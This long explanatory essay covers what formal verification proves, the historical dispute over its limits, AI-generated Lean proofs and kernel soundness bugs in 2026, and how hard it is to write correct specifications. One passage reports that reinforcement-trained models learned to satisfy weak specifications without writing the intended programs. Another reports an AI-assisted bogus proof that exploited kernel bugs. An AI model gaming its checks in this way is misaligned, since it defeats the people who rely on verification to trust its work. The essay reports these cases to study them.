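# How far formal verification reaches into real-world systems and neural networks

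## What does a formal proof about a system establish?

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a system, such as a program, a chip, a railway signal box or a neural network, behaves as a written specification requires. Engineers more often gain confidence in a system by testing it, which means running it on some inputs and looking at the results. A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried, while a proof can cover every possible input. However, the proof is about a mathematical description of the system, and that description may be wrong.

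Verification involves several things that should be kept distinct. People begin with an intention, usually a vague one, such as keeping a room comfortable or preventing two trains from colliding. A *specification* turns that intention into a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. A *system model* describes the system and its surroundings mathematically. The *implementation* is the code, hardware or network that actually runs, and it runs in physical reality, where sensors drift and people press buttons by accident. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar series of steps from desired properties to reality. The speaker, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, considers the gap at each step a substantial difficulty for every kind of formal method.

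A proof shows that a model of the system satisfies the specification. If someone has also defined exactly what the programming language means, the proof can cover the source code itself. A proof does not show that the specification captures what people intended, or that the running system behaves in the physical world as it does in the model. The *trusted base* is everything the proof relies on but does not establish, including the software that checks the proof.

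A successful verification yields a claim of a fixed form: *model M satisfies specification S under assumptions A*. Call one complete history of the system a behaviour. The claim is then:

> For every behaviour *b*: if M allows *b*, and A holds of *b*, then S holds of *b*.

The theorem applies only when its assumptions hold. If the assumptions contradict one another, no behaviour can meet them all, and the theorem is true only because it covers no behaviours. Careful verifiers therefore also check that at least one behaviour meets the assumptions.

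### A worked example

Suppose a controller reads the temperature of a room every 2 minutes. If the reading is below 77 degrees, it runs the heater until the next reading; otherwise it leaves the heater off. Heating adds at most 1 degree a minute, and the temperature never rises with the heater off. This description is the system model. The assumptions are that the reading equals the true temperature and that the room starts at 79 degrees or less. The specification is that the room never exceeds 80 degrees.

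Simulating this room for a year would still not cover every pattern of draughts and open doors. The proof instead uses an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is "the temperature is at most 79", which holds at the start by assumption. Now suppose it holds at some reading, and call the temperature at that reading *T*.

- If *T* is below 77, the heater runs for 2 minutes and adds at most 2 degrees, so the room stays below 79 throughout.
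- If *T* is between 77 and 79, the heater stays off and the temperature does not rise.

Either way, the room is at or below 79 at the next reading, and the same argument applies to every later reading. The room therefore never exceeds 79, which keeps it under the limit of 80. Finding the right invariant is often the hard part. "At most 78" would not have worked, because a room at 76.5 can reach 78.5.

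Several kinds of tool can do this reasoning or check it. A *model checker* tests the specification in every state that the system model can reach. For the heater, an engineer might round temperatures to tenths of a degree to make the number of states finite. If the tool finds a violation, it prints the path that leads there, such as the climb from 76.5 to 78.5. Engineers value these counterexamples as much as the proofs, and nobody has to write a proof by hand. The difficulty is the number of possible states, which doubles with every additional on/off variable. With 300 such variables, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Much of the skill in model checking is in handling large sets of states together instead of one at a time.

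*Automated solvers* work on formulas. A SAT ("satisfiability") solver looks for values that make a formula of true-or-false variables true. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers, arrays and other data. To prove a claim, the user gives the solver the claim's negation. If no values make the negation true, the claim holds. For the heater, the solver would look for a temperature of at most 79 at one reading that the rules can turn into more than 79 by the next. It would report that none exists, which proves the step. Some problems take too long to solve, and for some kinds of arithmetic no procedure can settle every case.

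With a *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Isabelle, a person writes the proof, automation fills in the routine steps, and a small part of the program, the *kernel*, checks every step. Proof assistants can express almost any mathematics, so they can handle systems with infinitely many states, but they have required a lot of expert work, which AI systems have begun to take over. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns users to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof, which is all Lean checks, from what the theorem means.

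### Breaking the guarantee

If the sensor reads 3 degrees low, then at a true temperature of 79.9 the controller gets a reading of 76.9 and switches on the heater, and 2 minutes later the room may be at 81.9. The proof is still valid, but the system model is wrong because it includes an accurate sensor. A better model would allow the reading to be up to *e* degrees low, and the same argument then gives a ceiling of 79 + *e*. The limit of 80 therefore holds only if the sensor reads at most 1 degree low, so the buyer needs a sensor at least that accurate. Sunlight through a window could also push the room past the limit, because it warms the room while the heater is off.

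The specification also allows a controller that never turns on the heater, even if the pipes freeze. A lower limit, say 60 degrees, would rule that controller out, but the system model is too weak to prove that any controller keeps to the limit. "At most 1 degree a minute" is compatible with a heater that gives no heat, and the model puts no bound on how fast the room cools. Someone would have to measure the heater's minimum output and the room's maximum cooling rate. A stronger specification usually needs a more detailed model, and so more assumptions about the world that might be wrong.

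Finally, the programmer types "greater than" where the model has "less than". The program now heats the room only when it is already warm, and nothing stops it at 80. The model and specification are both fine, but the implementation differs from the system in the proof. A proof about the source code would catch this error, but it would still assume that the compiler translates the code faithfully and that the chip executes it as its manual describes, unless somebody proves those things too.

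### The early dispute

Computer scientists argued about these limits while the tools were still very weak, partly because some founders of the field had claimed so much. John McCarthy held in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), which he had first presented by 1962, that a program is a mathematical object, and he called debugging "a mathematical disgrace". Tony Hoare wrote in 1969 that one can in principle find out everything a program will do in a given environment from its text by deduction alone.

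De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that such enthusiasts had misunderstood mathematics. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, retold it, generalised it and used it, not because a chain of formal steps exists somewhere. In one of their examples, an American and a Japanese team of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. The teams exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's error. A third group's proof later supported the Americans. De Millo and colleagues argued that program verifications never get this treatment because they are long, shallow and so dull that nobody will read them.

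They also objected that the requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so some step between them must be informal. Real specifications, they argued, are huge and keep changing (the payroll of the French railways involved more than 3,000 pay rates), and they saw no reason to expect a proof to carry over to a program that differs by one line. They predicted that a verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for a real-life program.

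Most of the letters that the journal printed that November in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, including those from Pomerantz and Glazer (1979), supported the paper, but two opposed it. Leslie Lamport compared testing a program to checking a theorem of geometry by drawing a few diagrams. In his view, a program without an argument for its correctness was a conjecture. W. D. Maurer answered the paper point by point. He distinguished whether a program meets its specification from whether the specification is what the users wanted. Only the first can be proved, he wrote, and in practice the second kind of error is usually more common. He denied that a verified program leaves its user ignorant of its limits, because the theorem states the conditions under which the program works. He also argued that changing one part of a program leaves most of the other proofs valid, since a main program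 with *n* subroutines needs *n* + 1 separate proofs. Nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces either, he added, but people learn to trust the compiler.

De Millo and colleagues replied that there was no objective evidence that verification improved confidence even as much as casual testing did. That was a fair complaint in 1979, and answering it required a record of verified software in use. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport credited their paper with excellent observations and admitted that verification had too many naive proponents, but he still thought the paper's conclusions were wrong.

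The step from requirement to specification is still informal, as Maurer conceded. The argument from unreadable proofs has held up less well. If a kernel checks every step, nobody needs to read the 20,000 lines. People only have to read the statement of the theorem, its assumptions and the kernel. The kernel is small and checks thousands of proofs, so it is a good candidate for the slow communal scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues admired. Their prediction about "VERIFIED" failed. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, describes seL4, the core of an operating system, as verified in all its functions.

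*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) shifted attention to the system model. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar. Nobody had verified the warning system, but Smith argued that a proof would have made no difference, because the designers had left the moon out of their model of the world and would have left it out of the specification too. Mathematics has a good theory of how programs relate to models, but Smith thought there was no theory of how models relate to the world.

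Smith also showed that a specification can fail to capture what its writer wanted. If it asks for a program that takes a number C and finds A and B with A × B = C, a provably correct program given 14 may return 1 and 14. If the specification is changed to rule out 1, the next version may return −1 and −14. Because a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree, Smith wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

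Smith's account of what a proof covers still holds, and the heater example supports it. But his new name understates the result in one respect, because agreement between two descriptions is more valuable when one of them is short enough for a person to judge. The requirement "never above 80 degrees" fits on one line, while the control program that satisfies it could run to thousands. Smith also granted that trying to prove a program correct often reveals errors. The lack of a theory linking model and world is also less serious than it sounds, because people can gather evidence about that link, for example by holding a calibrated thermometer next to the sensor.

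The philosopher Fetzer (1988) made the most sweeping attack on verification in *Program Verification*, arguing that it rests on an equivocation between algorithms and running programs. One can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine causes physical events, which nobody knows with mathematical certainty. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

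The replies were angry, but some were good. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the same journal, protested that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. The logician Barwise reviewed the exchange in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He reports that Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) replied that a physical logic gate behaves very nearly like the Boolean function that describes it, and that denying any useful relation between the two means denying that physics is possible. Dobson and Randell took the middle position that a proof rules out certain kinds of error, but that experience can still refute, and never establish, the claim that a program will execute correctly. In *Fetzer* (2019), Ladkin noted that the thesis is false if taken literally, because every program provably meets a specification that is always true. That refutation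 is sound, though such a specification is useless.

Barwise argued that both camps kept confusing a thing with its mathematical model. He pointed out that even Hoare's remark about a program's "environment" can be read two ways. If the word means the physical surroundings, the proof is impossible, as Fetzer claimed. If it means a mathematical description of them, the proof is possible, and it is as useful as the description is accurate. Fetzer is therefore right that no deduction can establish a fact about a physical computer without some observed fact among its assumptions. But his pessimism does not follow from that premise, because the same reasoning would discredit the calculations behind every bridge.

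Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary, and the seL4 team evidently does not think so. Gerwin Klein, a member of the team, told him that they still test code whose correctness the proof assumes and configurations the proof does not cover. They also measure timing and performance, test the system together with other software, and check that the verified interface is the one they meant to specify.

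Barwise, like Smith, also worried that the computer is easier to model than what surrounds it. A proof about a whole *computer system*, by which he meant the machine, its surroundings and its users, also requires a model of what the users believe and want and of the situations in which they will use the machine. He warned that in applications such as air traffic control, unexpected situations are always a danger, and by definition the model doesn't include them.

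## How much can automated proof now prove?

By the end of 2026 mathematicians were accepting proofs that nobody could read. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had thought that long machine-made proofs would convince nobody, because nobody would read them. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he found it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI system. He released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a traditional proof. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressed "full confidence" in the result.

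Nobody had to trust Claude for this, because only the checking of a proof has to be reliable, not the search for it. Take a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two primes. Finding the primes may take years, but anyone who has them can multiply them in a moment to check the answer, however they were found. Lean turns whatever an AI system writes into a complete record of elementary steps, and its kernel checks every one. The AI system can make any number of bad attempts without doing harm, provided that the kernel rejects them all and that the theorem finally proved is the one people wanted.

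### Checking the Riemann proof

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published a guide to such claims on his blog, Xena, titled *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He wrote that "checked in Lean" is a meaningful signal, but that for AI-generated code people first need to ask whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean itself.

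For the Riemann Hypothesis, the statement was the easy part. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a definition that experts had vetted. Put into ordinary notation, with ζ for the Riemann zeta function, it reads:

> If *s* is a complex number with ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote that line, so neither could have bent it to make the proof easier.

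Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the most detailed public set of checks, with Claude Code as his assistant. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled without errors. According to the joint statement, dozens of other people also compiled it and got the same exported proof.

A proof can compile in Lean without establishing its theorem, because a user can declare any statement to be an axiom, including the theorem itself, and Lean will accept whatever follows from it. Sutherland therefore had Lean list every axiom the result depends on and found three, all standard: the axiom of choice, a rule that logically equivalent statements are equal, and a rule for treating equivalent objects as one. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, which rules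 out a doctored definition of the zeta function.

The next step was to check that the code proved the right statement. Lean lets users define their own notation, so in 17 million lines it would be easy to prove something that only looks like the Riemann Hypothesis. The community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without proving it. Two independent tools compared this file with what Alpöge's code had proved, and both found a match. One of them, *comparator*, is the standard tool for checking Lean proofs from people or machines that might be dishonest.

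The last step was to check the logic with several kernels written by different people. Sutherland exported the proof as a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes. The file contained no running code, so nothing in the original source could interfere with the checker. A kernel called nanoda, written in Rust, accepted the file after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. A third, lean4lean, checked the compiled files one by one. It reached its step limit on five of them, but passed those too after Sutherland raised the limit.

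Some checks were incomplete when he last updated his page that evening. The official Lean kernel had accepted every compiled file but was still checking the export. The versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron shipped with the current Lean release had given no verdict, because they did not support one kind of definition that the proof uses. Only a newer version of con-leche supported it. By the next day, the joint statement listed the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron among the programs that had checked the export. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports Sutherland's estimate that the chance of anything being wrong is "approximately zero".

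That seems reasonable for this theorem. A mistake would have to get past several kernels at once, and the statement is short enough for any number theorist to judge. Mathematicians do not yet understand why the theorem is true, and the joint statement expresses hope for future work that will explain the new ideas in the proof.

### Fermat, the Stacks Project and the price of a proof

In September, Anthropic had released another giant proof, a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude translated the argument into Lean in 11 days with limited human guidance. Buzzard had been running a project to formalize the theorem by hand. In Xena's *FLT* (2026),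 he congratulated Anthropic and explained the mathematics. Claude had followed a 1995 exposition of the original argument, while Buzzard was formalizing a modern proof.

When Anthropic first sent him the code, his machine ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could make no claims about the code until he saw it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

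The Stacks Project is an open reference work on algebraic geometry and neighbouring fields that mathematicians have been extending since 2005. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that AI agents at the startup Axiom translated about 7,654 pages of it into some 16 million lines of Lean. Unlike the Riemann and Fermat proofs, which each end in a one-line statement, a reference work is valuable for its thousands of definitions and results that refer to one another, and a kernel cannot check whether those definitions are the ones a geometer would have meant.

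For comparison, Thomas Hales announced a project in 2003 to formalize his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and finished it in 2014. Buzzard had planned to spend five years formalizing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In an interview with Superinteressante, *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura recalls that Buzzard laughed in April when somebody asked him whether AI would help.

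Once people have fixed a precise statement, finding its proof no longer has to take years of expert labour. The computing may still be expensive, and announcements of such proofs report calendar days and lines of code more often than cost. Nobody announces the theorems an AI system failed to prove, so the famous successes don't give a success rate. Fixing the right statement matters too. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October, 290 of them with Lean code, and by Buzzard's count the code for about 38 does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI never claimed that it did). *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's best-known result, on the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof.

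### Can a bad proof get past the kernel?

All of this depends on the kernel, which turned out to have bugs in the summer of 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

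*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong. Lean users can define new types of data, such as lists and trees. When a definition refers to itself from inside another type, as when every node of a tree holds a list of trees, the kernel builds an auxiliary type to handle it. The auxiliary type omitted parameters that no field of the data mentioned, so the kernel never checked them. A malformed expression used as one of these parameters could lead to a proof of *False*, the statement that is never true. Because anything follows from a contradiction, the kernel could then be made to accept any statement as a theorem.

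Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example and reported it on 28 July, and the Lean team pushed a fix an hour later. De Moura stresses that the error was in the program, not in Lean's logic, and that ordinary Lean code could not trigger it. The exploit needed code that passes a definition directly to the kernel. But proofs from an untrusted source may contain such code, and according to the release notes for Lean (2026), the exploit worked even with comparator.

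More troubling, the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Running several kernels is supposed to help because two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake. In this case the mistakes were different. Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel neglected, but the old version had an unrelated bug elsewhere. The disproof exploited both bugs by putting an expression that the old nanoda would accept in the place that Lean's kernel never inspected. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI system had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

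This was one of several such bugs. Patrick Hulin had found another a few days before with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was harmless to anyone who used comparator, according to Lean (2026). A researcher at OpenAI then used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to examine the kernel. It found more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. For a further bug, however, nanoda also accepted the bogus proof, according to the notes in the Lean reference manual. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug too, because its author had ported that part from the official kernel. Separate kernels therefore add less protection than one would hope, because their authors read the same code and find the same things difficult.

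Someone can also fool a reader without touching the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of gibberish beside the blue ticks that Lean displays for a correct proof. The security firm had found an error in a low-level function for cutting up strings. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version under which Alpöge's proof compiled. The error is no reason to doubt that proof, given the other checks people ran on the exported file, but it shows why the ticks alone are not enough.

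Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, apart from publicity stunts that made it look that way. He still thinks the bugs call for a kernel with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, which he considers a better remedy than more kernels.

Mario Carneiro had been working towards that with lean4lean for years, but the theory was incomplete. At the end of July, Breitner asked Claude to try another approach, in which every expression in Lean would stand for a set and the checker would justify each of its steps as a fact about sets. After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and he gave it up.

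His second program, con-leche, relies on a single proof about the checker instead of justifying its steps as it runs. Claude wrote the checker under Breitner's close supervision, and also wrote the proof, which shows that whatever the checker accepts has an interpretation in set theory. *False* is never true in such an interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) calls con-leche the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

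The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which is less circular than it sounds. A bug in that kernel would matter here only if the proof of con-leche happened to rely on it, and people can check the same proof with other kernels.

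The compiler and the supporting code that turn con-leche into a running program could still contain bugs. To address this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to recur in Rust's, so if both programs accept a proof, a compiler bug is unlikely to be the reason. Both programs shipped with Lean on 15 October, five weeks before they were needed.

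Size may be the harder problem. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running external kernels will not scale that far.

### From theorems to programs

Verified software used to be very expensive. A standard example is CertiKOS, an operating-system kernel. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code, or nearly thirty lines of proof per line of code. Other projects have needed three to ten. De Moura recalls that at Microsoft, proving a program free of bugs cost ten times as much as building it, so people did it only for critical software such as cryptography.

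For software, benchmarks count failures as well as successes. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained openly available language models to write programs in Dafny, a language in which the specification is written alongside the code and an automated solver checks that the code meets it. The models earned a reward whenever the solver accepted their work. On the first set of problems, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

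Some of this success was hollow, because many of the specifications were weak and the models had learned to satisfy them without writing the program that the problem asked for. Tan removed the vulnerable problems and let the models see the solver's error messages and try again, and the share of problems solved rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Breitner's observation about Lean bugs should be read alongside this result, since these models exploited weak specifications without being told to, which no kernel could have prevented.

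Tan also tried to improve a language model's results without further training. His program splits a Lean problem into smaller goals, gives the model the error messages, and asks it for repairs. This raised the success rate on a pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2%, and on a larger set it solved 7 of 42 problems that had previously gone unsolved. It did poorly on tasks from a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses.

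Ahn and colleagues describe a similar drop. They write that AI systems in earlier studies often proved fewer than 30% of lemmas of middling difficulty from large verified systems. A lemma may depend on a long chain of others across many files, and a system that looks at one goal at a time misses most of what it needs. Their method searches for old proofs that unfolded in a similar way, rather than ones with similar wording, and in the best case it adds 26 percentage points. But they tested it with language models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, which were several generations out of date by late 2026, so the figures are better evidence of how difficult the work is than of what current systems can do.

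Agents running on large language models have verified the core of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. The core has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, about the size of CertiKOS, and manages files, interrupts and several processors that share memory. The work took 102 days, including building the framework in which the agents did the proofs, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

The blog kirancodes.me describes another case, in which ten agents working on their own wrote and proved a version of zlib, a widely used data compression program. The blog's author then tried to break it with automated tests. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the result that the application code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs. The tests found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that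 every Lean program relies on. In 1979 De Millo and colleagues complained that there was no objective evidence for the value of verification, and this is the sort of evidence they were asking for, though it comes from only one program.

### Why software is still harder

Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded one of several startups that now sell AI verification, thinks the methods that settled open conjectures will carry over to software. Cade Metz of the New York Times reports that these companies are building systems meant to do in hours or days what takes experts years. They have not reached that goal yet, and the xv6 result, which took 102 days for a small system, suggests how much faster the methods would need to become.

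Part of the difficulty is a shortage of examples. Tan notes that AI systems have far less verified code to learn from than formal mathematical proofs. AI systems may close that gap themselves, because one that can produce verified programs can also produce its own training material.

The lack of ready-made specifications will last longer. Number theorists had agreed on how to state the Riemann Hypothesis long before anyone wrote it in Lean, and that statement is stable. Most programs have no such statement. Somebody has to write down what the program should do, often while still deciding, and as Metz points out, designers cannot foresee everything that happens once real people use it. Programs also keep changing. De Millo and colleagues thought this alone would defeat verification. Automated proof search weakens their argument a good deal, because an AI system can repair overnight a proof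 that no engineer would have had the patience to redo. But it does not help decide whether the specification should have changed as well.

A proof about machine code also needs a mathematical description of what each processor instruction does. The xv6 project used an existing one for the RISC-V family of chips. That description contained a bug, and so did the tool that translates it into Lean. Both were errors in the system model, which a proof takes as given, and a proof that did not depend on the faulty parts would have succeeded without revealing either.

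## Why is it hard to write the right specification, and who notices when it is wrong?

A proof assumes that its specification is right, just as it assumes that its system model is right. If the specification is wrong, the kernel still accepts a valid proof, and people call the program verified. Whether anyone notices depends mostly on whether the specification demands too much or too little. If it demands too much, no correct program can meet it, so the proof fails and somebody has to find out why. If it demands too little, the proof succeeds, perhaps more easily than it should have, so nobody has a reason to look for a mistake in the specification.

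### Specifying a sort

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts lists of whole numbers, turning [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3, 3]. She might begin by requiring the output to be in order, meaning that no number is larger than the one after it. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. A function that always returns [1, 2, 3] does too, because the requirement doesn't relate the output to the input.

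She could add that the two lists must contain the same numbers. That rules out both of those functions, but it still allows [1, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 3], so she has to count copies as well. If count(*v*, *L*) is the number of times *v* occurs in the list *L*, the specification becomes:

> For every input *x* with output *y*, no number in *y* is larger than the one after it, and count(*v*, *y*) = count(*v*, *x*) for every number *v*.

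For whole numbers, this specification completely determines the output, because there is only one way to write a given collection of numbers in order. But it doesn't limit running time or memory use. A function that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds the sorted one is still provably correct. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion arrangements, so at a billion a second the function could take 77 years. The specification also leaves the order of ties open if the programmer adapts it to records, say to sort employees by age. Two employees aged 40 may come out in either order, which is a nuisance if the list was alphabetical and she wanted it to stay that way within each age.

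Besides leaving something out, she can write something false. If she requires each number to be *smaller* than the next, no output is acceptable for [3, 1, 3], because the two 3s have to be next to each other. She will discover this mistake when she tries to prove her function correct.

A requirement can hold *vacuously* because the situation it covers never arises. Suppose a specification requires a function to return the original list if it runs out of memory. If the system model assumes unlimited memory, this never happens, so every function meets the requirement, including one that would destroy the list in that situation.

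A proof may rest on assumptions that nothing satisfies. Suppose a programmer wants to promise results only for lists of 1 to 1,000 numbers, but writes the length condition as "fewer than 1 and more than 1,000". No list meets this condition, so she can prove any function correct.

### Statements in mathematics

Mathematicians have the same difficulty when they state a theorem in Lean. In his November post on Xena, Buzzard gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is about natural numbers instead of positive whole numbers. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It compiles anyway, because a false statement is still meaningful, but no proof of it will compile. The bad statement therefore does little harm as a goal, but it would do more as an assumption in another theorem, since anything follows from a falsehood.

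A mathematician who knows Lean can quickly find the stray zero, but other statements depend on far more code. In the Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom announced this year, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The theorem lists all the building blocks of finite groups, including 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, so their definitions are in an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, not counting any proof.

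Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If somebody had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and could not be proved. But this only catches errors that make the list too short. A definition loose enough to include every finite simple group would make the theorem provable but worthless.

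In the 38 or so OpenAI papers whose Lean code omits the main theorem, the Lean statement may be correct, but it is about a different result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, with no restrictions. The main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers an impressive achievement but not the headline result. Readers who see only that a paper "comes with Lean code" may wrongly assume that the code proves its main theorem.

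### Reading and writing temporal logic

A sorting function gives its answer and stops. Controllers, servers and signal boxes keep running, and what people want from them usually concerns the order of events. Engineers often write such requirements in *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "at some point, now or later", X means "at the next step", and U means "until". A typical formula is:

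> G(request → F reply)

A formula might require that whenever there is a request, a reply comes at that moment or later. It puts no limit on the wait, so a reply after ten years would satisfy it. One reply may also answer a hundred earlier requests. If a fault prevents anyone from making a request, the formula holds because there are no requests to answer.

*Signal temporal logic*, or STL, adds measured quantities and deadlines. *ReasonSTL* (2026) defines `F[a,b]` as "at some point between *a* and *b* steps from now" and `G[a,b]` as "throughout" that interval. With one step per minute, a specification for the heated room might be `G[0,1440](T < 60 → F[0,10](T ≥ 60))`. This means that whenever the temperature falls below 60 degrees during the day, it must be back to at least 60 within ten minutes.

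These languages are small, and people who build tools on them usually assume that users understand what they write. Two researchers began to doubt this at a talk about planning for robots. The speaker made a mistake in his short introduction to LTL, and neither he nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed it. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports the resulting study, which ran in four rounds over two years.

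In the first round, 90 students in a university logic course answered questions about LTL and wrote new ones for one another. The team turned the most interesting questions into a survey for 57 students the following year. They then asked 29 researchers questions from that survey. All 29 had seen LTL before, and 22 worked at least partly in formal methods. In the last round, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud so that the team could distinguish careless mistakes from misconceptions.

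Greenman and colleagues asked students and experienced researchers to translate formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) into English, translate English into LTL, and judge whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. Both groups made similar mistakes, and there were errors in all three tasks. Participants made the most errors when translating English into LTL, which is what people do when they write a specification.

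One of the questions shows how easily this happens. The sentence to translate is "If x1 is ever true at some point, x2 must always be true." The English is ambiguous. A writer could translate it as F x1 → G x2, which requires x2 to hold from the beginning, even before x1 comes true, or as G(x1 → G x2), which requires x2 only from the moment x1 comes true. A verification tool will check whichever formula it gets, without warning that the writer meant the other.

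Reading someone else's specification may be no easier. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, to judge whether sets of STL constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a grid-based game of capture the flag. Their accuracy averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Accuracy varied significantly with familiarity with formal methods, level of education and whether the specification was valid.

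Siu and colleagues conclude that their data do not support the common belief that formal specifications are inherently easy to interpret. They recommend better presentation and training, and want researchers to test both before making that claim again. Neither experiment shows how often working engineers get a specification wrong. The students in the LTL study all came from one university, and few researchers took part. Siu and colleagues used a game on a grid, which is very different from an aircraft. In practice, people also have tools that can show them examples of what a formula allows. Still, a short requirement is valuable largely because a person can judge whether it is right, and these results suggest that people do this much less reliably than advocates of verification tend to assume.

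### Can AI systems write them?

Measured success rates for AI-written specifications range from about 2% to 99%, mostly because researchers judged correctness in different ways.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) built *VERINA*, a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, each with a specification that people had checked. They wanted a specification written by a language model to accept every correct program and reject every wrong one. One task is to remove the element at position *k* from a list. Positions start at 0, so the reference specification assumes that *k* is less than the length of the list. If a model writes "less than the length minus 1" instead, the specification doesn't cover the last element, and a program that fails only there will pass. If it writes "less than the length plus 1", *k* can equal the length, where there is nothing to remove, and a correct program will fail.

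The evaluation first uses an automated prover to check whether two specifications agree. When the prover cannot decide, as is usually the case, the evaluation uses tests instead, typically five correct examples and a dozen incorrect ones. OpenAI's o3, the best language model in the original experiments, wrote a specification that passed in both directions for 52.3% of the tasks.

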